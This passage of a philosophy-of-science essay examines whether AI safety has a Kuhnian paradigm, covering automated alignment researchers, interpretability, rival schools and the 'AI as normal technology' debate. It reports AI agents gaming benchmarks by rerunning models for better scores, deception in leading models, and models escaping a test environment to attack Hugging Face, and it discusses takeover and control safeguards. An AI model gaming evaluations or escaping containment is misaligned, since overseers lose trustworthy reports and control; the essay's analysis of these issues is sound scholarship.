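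The agents' choice of methods is more informative about the paradigm. In 98 percent of their proposals on sycophancy, the target model generated its own non-sycophantic answers and was then trained on them, an approach that builds on a well-known earlier paper. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. AI agents are not a scientific community, and these all read the same survey and each other's results. Still, the literature on these problems contains worked examples clear enough for a newcomer to apply.

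Researchers have built other similar systems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and other failures with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

### Whether a scored task is a puzzle

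A puzzle in Kuhn's sense needs an expected solution and rules about what counts as one, and the ten tasks have both. In the study, a monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. These attempts count as cheating only because everyone involved knows what a real solution would be.

It is harder to say what the score measures. The man who measured wavelengths could appeal to optical theory. Chen and colleagues have no comparable theory connecting a benchmark score to the danger from a deployed system, and they call their evaluations proxies. They have some evidence that the scores reflect more than the tests themselves. Petri results improved as the benchmark scores rose, and agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised. But Anthropic acknowledges that nobody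 tested whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is now a normal part of building a model.

In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The model reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was optimising for the Petri audit, so Petri was no longer an independent check, and the model's score on it doesn't establish how much safer the model became.

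The two published versions of the study describe the benchmarks' role differently. In the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The other version says only that benchmarks chosen in advance decide this, rather than open-ended human judgment. The second description is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and a language model grades some of the answers.

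The researchers picked these ten failures partly because people can measure them. Much of the rest of alignment research involves vague tasks whose results people find hard to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on such tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to begin with measurable failures, and they don't claim that their results extend to failures that are harder to measure.

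Kuhn warned that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that it can't turn into puzzles. A scored task can therefore be a good puzzle even if the score has little to do with the danger that made people care about the task, but only for people who accept the score. Prosaic researchers can recognise a solution to "reduce deception on these benchmarks", while someone like Wentworth would say that the solution addresses the wrong problem.

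### Interpretability's inherited paradigm

Mechanistic interpretability is a useful test case because people in the field have argued about whether it has a paradigm. In 2024, some of them argued that it lacked a good one, meaning one that explains the existing data, covers many different cases, and gives researchers something to build on. Anthropic had published a mathematical framework in 2021 that breaks the computation of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, into many nearly linear parts. The critics considered this framework rigorous and general, but too low-level to answer questions such as whether a model has goals.

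The linear representation hypothesis is a higher-level claim that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an input. When researchers fail to find a direction for some concept, they can't tell whether their data were poor, the model represents the concept in another way, or the model doesn't use the concept at all. The hypothesis therefore explains successes afterwards better than it predicts them.

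Lee Sharkey takes the opposite position in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). He argues that interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, because it inherited one from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of intelligence through networks of simple units. Both fields assume that networks represent things, and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. Interpretability researchers also use methods like those of neuroscientists. They look for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, as Hubel and Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959, and they switch off parts of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do by cooling parts of a brain. Both groups value the same kind of result, such as finding a neuron that responds to a particular person. Neuroscientists reported one for Jennifer Aniston in 2005, and interpretability researchers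 reported one for Donald Trump in 2021.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees two smaller ones, which he calls waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers tried to show that neural networks contain structure people can understand, which some colleagues doubted. They found neurons that responded to recognisable things and traced how these neurons connect into circuits. The anomaly was that many neurons responded to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists had known of such cells since perhaps 1998, but interpretability researchers had not adopted that part of the paradigm.

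Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, offered an explanation. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are almost at right angles. If few features of the input are present at any one time, a network can give each feature its own direction with only slight interference between them. A single neuron will then help represent several features. Sharkey dates the second wave from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues studied this effect in small models.

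Researchers then looked for a way to recover the separate features, and again found one that neuroscientists already used. Sparse dictionary learning describes a model's activations *x* as a sum of directions *d*, each multiplied by a strength *f*:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

The dictionary contains more directions than the model has neurons at that point, but most of the strengths are zero for any given input. Researchers commonly achieve this by penalising the total strength during training. The penalty also makes the remaining strengths too small, a fault called shrinkage. In an example of normal science, several groups soon published corrections for shrinkage, and nobody took it as a reason to doubt that features exist.

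Other anomalies have been harder to resolve. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature. A small dictionary misses some features, while a larger one splits a feature into several narrower ones, so it is unclear which size gives the right list. The theory also doesn't explain why features lie in particular geometric arrangements, or what it means for a feature to span several layers. The method has had mixed results on practical tasks. Sharkey thinks a discouraging 2025 paper by Smith and colleagues pushed the field into crisis, though he adds that some researchers remain committed to the approach and are still making progress.

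Sharkey hopes a third wave will come from parameter decomposition, which his own team works on. It breaks up the network's parameters (the numbers fixed by training), rather than its activations, into components that add up to the original parameters. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. For example, removing a component that stores the fact that the sky is blue should not affect answers about anything else. A feature would then be whatever property of the input activates one of these components. Sharkey says this could resolve the anomalies in theory, but the methods were not yet robust enough to show it in practice.

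This account fits Kuhn's description of a crisis fairly well, because the disagreements are specific and concern a method that most of the people involved had used. The claim about inheritance is weaker. One reader with a background in neuroscience objected that researchers in nearly every science turn something up or down to see what happens, and that many of the shared ideas date from a time when neuroscience and AI were hardly separate. Sharkey himself calls the question subjective, and accepts that interpretability could count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning, where researchers have had to fight for its recognition.

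### A paradigm and a good paradigm

Adam Shai agreed with much of Sharkey's post but doubted that parameter decomposition was very different from what came before. To make the point, he rewrote Sharkey's case for decomposing parameters as a case for decomposing activations, which the field already does. Sharkey replied that he had not yet called parameter decomposition a new paradigm. Shai also suspected that people who call interpretability pre-paradigmatic mean that it has no useful paradigm, and he asked what difference the choice of words makes to a researcher. Sharkey wasn't sure that it made much difference.

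TsviBT wanted a single word for fields with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, and proposed "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". Another commenter asked why "lacks good paradigms" wouldn't do. TsviBT replied that such fields share features that affect how people should do research and bring in newcomers, and that having a word for them makes it easier to coordinate.

His distinction is useful, but the category combines two quite different situations. A newcomer to interpretability in 2025 could read Sharkey's anomalies and choose one to work on. But later that year, TsviBT himself told newcomers to alignment that no list of its problems existed. A field in crisis has trained people, working methods and a fairly clear idea of what a better theory must explain, even if its current theory is bad.

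Researchers can also work productively within a paradigm and still learn little about what they want to know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), which another of Sharkey's readers recommended, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip whose workings engineers already understood completely. The methods produced plenty of results but did not reveal how the chip processes information. If interpretability inherited its paradigm from neuroscience, it may have inherited this weakness too.

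One response is to judge interpretability by what people can do with it, which requires methods that improve some practical task but not a complete theory of neural networks. Marks defended this pragmatic attitude in his 2026 reply to Ngo, arguing that applications help researchers tell real insights from illusory ones. He added that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of illusory progress. Ngo prefers research that tries to understand a surprising phenomenon, because asking only whether a method works yields so little information. But he and Marks had similar views of the state of the field. Ngo said he was praising the early work on circuits and transformers, not sparse dictionaries or the typical interpretability paper.

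The pragmatic test makes it easier to agree on what counts as success. It could also make interpretability less distinct as a field, because a researcher who only wants to detect deception has no reason to prefer explaining the network's internals over using a simpler method that works equally well.

### Dominant and adequate

A paradigm is dominant if most of a community learns from it and works within it. An adequate paradigm for AI safety would be one in which solving the puzzles reduces the danger. In most of Kuhn's examples, little outside the science depended on whether the dominant paradigm was also adequate. The particle theory of light was dominant and wrong, and physicists had decades to replace it. AI safety exists to prevent harm, so its researchers could do excellent normal science and still fail if that work doesn't reduce the danger.

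The evidence that one paradigm dominates is fairly good within the large AI companies, where researchers share methods, copy each other's successes and set each other scored problems. It is weaker for AI safety as a whole, since Ngo's history is mostly about three companies and he doesn't count how many people work on what. None of this evidence does much to show whether the paradigm is adequate. Ngo and Wentworth both think something like a paradigm has formed and that it is failing.

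The best argument that prosaic alignment is adequate relies on each generation of AI helping people make the next one safe, so today's methods do not have to work on a superhuman system. Marks's condition is that each generation must not take over and must be useful and honest enough to give that help. If every generation meets this condition, small improvements matter a great deal, such as a method that makes the next model slightly less likely to sabotage safety research.

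Ngo objects that developers get no reliable signal of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan will appear to be working until it fails. He would rather ask whether each generation gains more power for itself than people gain by using it, though he admits control is hard to define. Chen and colleagues raise a related difficulty with their own approach. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but the worst failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Fixes for those failures would take far longer to test, so alignment could fall behind capabilities even if researchers kept solving every puzzle they set themselves.

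## The view that several paradigms compete

Margaret Masterman argued that Kuhn had overlooked a common situation in which a field has too many paradigms (*The Nature of a Paradigm*, 1970, in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*). If AI safety is in this situation, several groups could each be doing real science while the field as a whole keeps arguing about fundamentals.

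### Masterman's typology

Masterman sorted Kuhn's many uses of "paradigm" into three groups. Metaphysical paradigms are ways of seeing the world, such as a set of beliefs or a myth. Sociological paradigms are the working habits of a community, built around an achievement its members all recognise. Construct paradigms are tools for solving puzzles, such as a textbook, an instrument or an analogy.

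Philosophers had mostly read Kuhn in the metaphysical sense. Masterman thought the construct sense was basic, because nobody can solve a puzzle with a world-view alone. In her account, a new science begins with a trick that works and the insight that it applies to the subject, and a proper theory comes much later. Her most striking example was the genetic code, where biologists used their existing picture of language, with its letters, words and punctuation, to describe something chemical.

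Masterman also thought Kuhn had confused several different conditions when he wrote about young sciences. In non-paradigm science, nobody has a working technique. Researchers collect whatever facts are easy to get, each starts from the beginning, and the result is hard to distinguish from philosophy. In multiple-paradigm science, researchers have several working techniques, and each technique defines its own small field. She put the psychology, social science and information science of her day in this class. Dual-paradigm science comes just before a revolution, when two paradigms compete for the same field.

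Each school in a multiple-paradigm field can solve real puzzles, because a puzzle only requires a group that agrees on what counts as solving it. But each school's technique is narrower than the subject people care about, and the techniques imply conflicting definitions of that subject, so a school can't show outsiders that its solutions advance the whole field. Masterman concluded that such a field makes local progress but no long-run progress until somebody finds a deeper and cruder paradigm that absorbs the others or makes them collapse.

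In his reply, Kuhn praised her remarks on new sciences and gave up the phrase "pre-paradigm period". Alignment researchers who call their field pre-paradigmatic are therefore using a term he dropped.

Masterman admitted that she could tell a new line of research from a whole new science only in hindsight. She also saw researchers copying one another's techniques without checking whether they suited the subject, and complained that computers gave this work "a spurious impression of genuine scientific efficiency". Ngo and Wentworth say something similar about prosaic alignment, though Masterman still counted bad normal science as science.

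### Four schools

At least four approaches to AI safety might count as schools with their own paradigms: agent foundations, prosaic alignment, the ethics and sociotechnical tradition, and the "AI as normal technology" view. The ethics and sociotechnical tradition studies harms such as bias and surveillance, and treats them as products of AI systems together with the institutions that use them. The "AI as normal technology" view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. The table simplifies all four, and many researchers fit more than one row or none.

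| School | Founding assumption | Model piece of work | What counts as progress | What it thinks others get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Safety depends on general properties of agents, however people build them | Logical induction | A definition that captures the right property, or a theorem about it | They experiment before they understand the problem |
| Prosaic alignment | Advanced AI will come from roughly present methods | InstructGPT | A measured improvement in a model's behaviour that others can reproduce | They theorise about systems they cannot test |
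| Ethics and sociotechnical work | Harm depends on who uses a system, on whom, and under what rules | *Gender Shades* | Evidence of a harm, and a change that reduces it or makes someone answer for it | They neglect present harms for hypothetical ones |
| AI as normal technology | AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it | Paul David's history of electrification | Evidence about real use, and defences that hold when a model fails | They mistake test scores for usefulness and expect too much from alignment |

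Theorems, benchmark scores and differences in error rates are different measures, and no school has a way to convert one into another. This is what Masterman meant by techniques that imply conflicting definitions.

The schools also differ in how developed their constructs are. In 2016, researchers at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It solved a clearly stated problem. But Dovetail, an agent foundations group, says that its own problems still lack well-defined success criteria, so agent foundations seems to have a strong way of seeing but few tools that a newcomer could use.

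Prosaic alignment has many such tools, as the experiments with automated researchers showed. Its proponents' complaint about theory also has support elsewhere in the field. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their community had made. One of the most common themes was that the community relied too much on theoretical argument. Many of the experts criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so its side is missing.

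*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is a good exemplar in Kuhn's sense because its method is easy to reuse. They tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Anyone with a suitable set of photographs can run the same test on another program.

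### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. The essay's stated aim is to set out a worldview rather than defend a proposition, so it begins as a paradigm in Masterman's metaphysical sense. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

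The main distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw is between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them. They argue that methods can improve quickly but adoption takes decades, because organisations have to change how they work. They rely on Paul David's study of electrification. David found that factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned the layout around production lines. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, the benefits had still not appeared in productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electricity to guide research on a different subject, as biologists did with the picture of language.

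They have started to solve puzzles this way. In February 2026 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published an application of the framework to legal services. It also announced their paper with Stephan Rabanser, an attempt to measure the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably. Their interest in that gap comes from examples like a tool for predicting sepsis. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and it did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals.

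In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by dividing the feared outcome into two steps. More capable AI systems first gain more power over the world, and then people lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to align AI to make its power harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent the first step with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, and they expect alignment to play only a small part.

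They apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They say a system would have to prove itself on smaller jobs long before anyone gave it that much responsibility. If a robot was sent to buy paperclips quickly and it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

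This argument is good for clumsy systems but less convincing for a deceptive one, which would behave well on the small jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can examine the inside of a model and better AI also helps detect deception. Their opponents see the same evidence but expect a superintelligent system to defeat any such check.

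Narayanan and Kapoor therefore class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, one whose true size may be zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurement showed which. They think research could settle some of the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment in the same way, whereas observation is much less likely to settle the chance of a nuclear war.

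### What belongs in the field

The number of competing schools depends on how the field is defined, which is also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the simplest definition, harm prevention, against two narrower ones that they find in practice. One restricts the field mostly or entirely to catastrophic harm from future systems. The other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies the hazards of engineered systems and estimates how likely they are.

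People can slip from one definition to another without noticing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that Wikipedia's article on AI safety opened with the broad definition and then said that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

Each definition includes a different set of schools. The catastrophic definition includes agent foundations and much of prosaic alignment, but only marginally includes the ethics tradition. The engineering definition includes technical tests of AI systems and can include sociotechnical work, but it excludes theoretical arguments about what advanced agents would want. The simple definition includes all of these. It would also include Narayanan and Kapoor's work on accidents and misuse, although they write about the AI safety community as an opposing camp.

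Even the simple definition leaves out part of the ethics tradition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and that people can tell when it has occurred. Some researchers instead ask who has the legitimate authority to automate a decision, or whether anyone can measure fairness at all. Work that questions either assumption often falls outside the field.

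The choice of definition influences who gets funding and whom governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the simple definition partly because they expect it to reduce more harm. That is a reason to adopt the definition, but it does not show that researchers already share one. If the catastrophic definition is right, the main contest is between agent foundations and prosaic alignment, whereas the simple definition covers at least four schools.

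### Different topics or different paradigms

Heart specialists and cancer specialists work on different diseases without belonging to rival paradigms. Researchers who study bias in AI and those who study deception may likewise just have different topics.

One test is whether each school would accept the other's result as a solution to the problem it was meant to solve. By this test, the ethics tradition and prosaic alignment differ mainly in topic. A researcher who worries about power-seeking AI can agree that *Gender Shades* found a real fault and still choose to work on something else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also cite a 2023 proposal by Laura Weidinger and colleagues to unite research on social harms and extreme risks under one sociotechnical approach. Such a merger would be hard to imagine if the two groups could not accept each other's results.

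Agent foundations and prosaic alignment come out differently, since TsviBT hardly counted the experiment on models that learn to cheat as alignment research.

The normal technology view is somewhere in between. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that alignment training has reduced harmful outputs, but they deny that it can be the main defence against misuse, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would rather improve email filters and browser protections. Prosaic researchers could accept this argument about fraud, but many think aligning a much more capable system is a different problem.

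Some apparent differences in founding assumptions are choices about priorities. Seven of the people McLean interviewed expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven said that researchers should concentrate on current models however likely that resemblance was, because those are the systems they can study. So a researcher can work on prosaic alignment without believing its founding assumption.

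The objection therefore reduces the number of rival paradigms but doesn't eliminate them. Researchers with different priorities may also be working in different paradigms, because paradigms can differ over which problems matter.

### How well the schools understand one another

Many people in these schools read each other closely, and some change their minds, whereas one might expect people with incommensurable paradigms to talk past each other. Critics raised the same objection to Kuhn, and he replied in Lakatos and Musgrave's edited volume that "incommensurable" had never meant "incomparable". He said that people with rival theories do communicate, but that they face a translator's difficulty, since a sentence in one language may have no exact equivalent in the other.

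Misunderstanding between paradigms is worst when both sides use the same word with different meanings. Chemists classed alloys as compounds before John Dalton's atomic theory and as mixtures afterwards. A chemist who didn't notice the change could misread an older colleague even though every term was familiar.

A recent exchange between two of the camps is one place to look for such words. *AI 2027*, also published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and AI soon surpasses people. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind it, later published a blog post called "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal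 Technology* with their opponents, working from a first draft by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together.

The statement, which Asterisk published in November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement. Several depend on the term "strong AGI". People used it in different senses, so the group defined it as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor still regarded AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, which no laboratory could produce just by making language models larger. The *AI 2027* team thought that automating AI research could be enough to produce it. These differences over the term are close to the problem Kuhn described, and the group dealt with them as a translator would, by agreeing on a working definition and noting where it didn't fit.

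With that definition, both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Their arguments were not entirely circular, because they could name an outcome that would count against them.

The two sides also agreed on much about the near future. They expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, but thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They wanted independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and they wanted governments to watch for companies rapidly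 improving their AI in secret.

The *AI 2027* team treated some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought benchmarks measured real work poorly, so high scores would not show that AI could do people's jobs. Since both sides expected high scores, the scores alone could not settle this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought other safeguards could keep AI under control even if alignment remained unsolved, while the *AI 2027* team expected those safeguards to fail as AI became superhuman. Three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

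The statement is strong evidence that these two groups understand each other, but weaker evidence that they share a paradigm, because they agreed on forecasts and policies without adopting each other's model problems. It doesn't show how researchers in agent foundations or the ethics tradition would get on with either group. Other exchanges have been less patient. In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

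In the April essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that evidence was unlikely to resolve the camps' differences. By November they were working with their opponents on measurements that might show early which future was coming. If both sides trusted such a measurement, they would have something that Masterman's multiple-paradigm fields lack.

Their policies may also have moved a little closer together. The April essay warned that people who fear superintelligence want to concentrate control over AI, which would make ordinary abuses of power worse. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by requiring more transparency and spreading power across more companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor had already asked for both, though they opposed drastic measures based on the fear of superintelligence.

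The same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident caused panic among people who fear advanced AI, while others called it a marketing stunt. An article from the University of Sydney, taking a position close to the normal technology view, blamed OpenAI's poor security and said the models had simply found loopholes while trying to solve the test. Poor security can explain how the models got out, but their search for a way out can still be evidence about how more capable systems will behave.

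## The view that Kuhn's categories do not fit AI safety

People who say that AI safety has no paradigm, one paradigm or several all assume that Kuhn's scheme applies to it. Some critics think it doesn't. Kuhn described how researchers came to understand light, electricity and the motion of the planets, whereas people in AI safety want to prevent a catastrophe. If that difference matters enough, it makes little sense to ask whether the field has a paradigm.

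### Pressing problems and puzzles

Kuhn supplied the critics with an argument. In the fourth chapter of *Structure*, he writes that really pressing problems, such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace, are "often not puzzles at all", largely because they may have no solution. He asks the reader to imagine a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two boxes. Somebody might complete it, but failure would not show a lack of skill. Kuhn thinks normal science seems to advance so quickly partly because its practitioners stick to problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving.

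Preventing an AI catastrophe looks like a pressing problem in this sense, because nobody has shown that people can reliably control a system much more capable than they are. It may also depend on every developer, as a lasting peace depends on every government. A cure for cancer would help patients in one hospital even if other hospitals ignored it. But if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a technical solution that some developers ignored would leave everyone in danger.

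A problem that is not a puzzle in Kuhn's sense can still contain many puzzles. Nobody has a general cure for cancer, but researchers have worked out how particular mutations make cells divide, and doctors now cure most children with leukaemia. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues gave their AI agents to fix were also puzzles of this kind. So Kuhn's remark doesn't show that people in AI safety can't do normal science.

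It does suggest caution about what their normal science would achieve. Someone working on the mixed jigsaw could correctly join many pieces from the same box and still be unable to finish the picture. Alignment researchers could likewise solve many small puzzles without learning whether the whole problem has a solution.

### An artefact instead of a discovery

A LessWrong commenter made a more direct attack on the use of Kuhn in 2024. The comment appeared under *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation*, a post in praise of Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, which is a history of how people learned to measure temperature. Another reader had called the book a sort of unofficial canon for people who study how pre-paradigmatic science happens. The commenter answered that the community overrates this way of thinking and undervalues case studies of complex engineering, such as the Apollo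 programme, and gave five reasons:

1. Not everyone accepts Kuhn's ideas, and they have no clear empirical support beyond the case studies in his book.
2. Words like "preparadigmatic" often cause misunderstandings.
3. AI safety aims to produce a particular artefact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Physicists without a shared framework can disagree completely about what they are trying to achieve, but people in AI safety mostly agree about ends and are confused about means.
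4. Physicists can often find a concept, such as temperature, that makes the world follow simple laws. Theories of AI agents will probably be messier and more like biology, so most of the work will come after researchers broadly understand what is going on and can communicate.
5. Until recently there were no artificial agents to study, so nobody could develop testable theories of them. Kuhn's account therefore suits interpretability better than it suits the rest of alignment.

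The argument about artefacts would do the most damage to Kuhn's scheme if it were sound. A team that wants to build something can try several designs and keep the one that performs best, even if its members disagree about the underlying theory. But the Apollo engineers could state their goal in a sentence and everyone would know when they had achieved it, while "good for humanity" is much vaguer. TsviBT thinks researchers have barely addressed what values are, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power AI systems gain than rely on making a superintelligence benevolent. Kuhn's defenders also describe alchemists as agreeing about ends while being confused about means, so the same combination in AI safety hardly shows that his account is irrelevant.

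The Apollo engineers also had Newton's mechanics to calculate with. Engineers can often ignore disputes about fundamentals because scientists have already settled the ones that matter for the job. AI developers have no comparable theory of why a large network behaves as it does, so they are closer to the early thermometer makers Chang describes. Those investigators needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, to compare two instruments. Boiling water seemed a good candidate, but nobody could check that its temperature was fixed without a thermometer, and the temperature turned out to vary during boiling. They used imperfect fixed points anyway and corrected the foundations as they went along. Their history supports the commenter's view that people can make useful things before they have a theory, and it also shows that much of their work was finding out what they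 were measuring.

The complaint about Kuhn's evidence has some support from outside AI safety. The writer David Chapman, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019), objects that Kuhn reuses the same atypical examples and that most sciences don't work like fundamental physics. This is a good reason not to expect AI safety to pass through Kuhn's stages in order. The prediction that theories of agents will resemble biology is less of a problem for Kuhn, because an exemplar doesn't have to be an elegant law. Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on brain cells gave neuroscientists a method to copy, but no law like *f* = *ma*.

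The last of the five reasons is already out of date, since researchers now have plenty of artificial agents to experiment on. The commenter expected this, and said that Kuhn's account would become more useful as people learned to measure qualities such as agency and misalignment.

Other alignment researchers keep the idea of a paradigm but apply it more loosely, without requiring a single paradigm for the whole field. They point out that a science can have a firm paradigm for the problems it has solved and several disputed proposals for the rest.

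### Programmes that compete

Imre Lakatos, who co-edited the book containing Masterman's paper, offered the best-known alternative to Kuhn. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, he radically revised Karl Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science. Popper had asked whether observations could refute a theory. Lakatos thought scientists rarely abandon a theory because observations contradict it, and he judged whole research programmes over time instead.

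For Lakatos, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. When the moon's orbit did not match the calculations, astronomers kept Newton's law, which belonged to the core, and Clairaut corrected the mathematics in the belt. Lakatos considered such adjustments legitimate if they led to new discoveries. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a new theory as scientific only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts that its predecessor or rival could not offer. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict such facts and observation confirms at least some of them, and degenerating if its members only explain things after they happen. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return, and it did in 1758, sixteen years after his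 death. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxists who explained afterwards why the revolution had not begun in the most industrialised countries.

This standard leads to a different conclusion from Kuhn's. Lakatos regarded normal science as just a research programme with a monopoly, and he thought such monopolies were rare and undesirable. On his view, the existence of rival schools doesn't show that AI safety is immature, and researchers shouldn't hope for one school to win quickly. They should examine separately what each programme predicted.

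Prosaic alignment does better by Lakatos's test than by Kuhn's. Christiano's forecasts didn't give researchers a solved problem to imitate, but they were risky when he made them, and Ngo thinks they came true. Lakatos would give the programme credit for that. The credit is limited because the forecasts were about how AI would develop, and a person could get that right and still be wrong about which training methods will keep a very capable system safe.

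The linear representation hypothesis in interpretability does worse because it mostly explains successes after the fact, which is a symptom of degeneration. Researchers in agent foundations have made few predictions that anyone can check yet, because most of their claims concern ideal agents or systems that don't exist.

Lakatos advised patience with young research programmes, and one of his examples was William Prout's. In 1815 Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute him, so somebody who judged his programme in 1850 would have dismissed it too early. A century after Prout's proposal, chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37.

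The same patience makes the standard a weaker guide to action. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, pointed out that if a degenerating programme can always recover, nobody can say when it is unreasonable to keep working on it. Lakatos replied that people may stick with a losing programme as long as they admit its poor record, but that journals may reject their papers and foundations may refuse to fund them. That rule is usable in a science that can wait decades for results, but an AI safety funder who followed it might withdraw support from the right programme shortly before its first success, or discover that the wrong programme was degenerating only after people had relied on it.

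The standard is still useful in disputes over recent events. After the attack on Hugging Face, each camp had an explanation ready. Lakatos would have looked at what they had published beforehand and given little credit for a prediction vague enough to fit almost any misbehaviour.

### Technologies and markets

Some critics think AI safety should be compared with a technology, since its subject is something people build. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi proposed a theory of how technologies change. He thought technical and economic forces together produced a technological paradigm. Earlier economists, in his view, had treated technical progress either as a response to what buyers want or as a consequence of scientific advances largely independent of the economy.

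A technological paradigm consists of a model of the technology and the problems the model presents. The microprocessor is one such model, and a typical problem is how to fit more computing power onto it. As engineers solve these problems, they move the technology along a trajectory and tend to overlook possibilities outside it. Cimoli and Dosi later related this process to how companies are organised and to wider institutions, which change along with the technology.

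In AI, the model would be a large neural network that developers train on a great deal of text and then refine by reinforcement learning. The trajectory is towards systems that do more tasks at a lower cost. RLHF fits this picture because customers wanted chatbots that did what they asked. If Dosi's theory is right, we would expect companies to fix faults that annoy customers sooner than faults that might matter only in a much more powerful system.

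However, Dosi's theory is mostly Kuhn's scheme under another name, since Dosi deliberately gave technological paradigms a role similar to that of scientific ones. Applied to AI safety, it gives the same answer as the view that prosaic alignment dominates, except that the paradigm belongs to the AI industry and alignment researchers work inside it. Dosi's theory also explains the paradigm's dominance by its commercial success.

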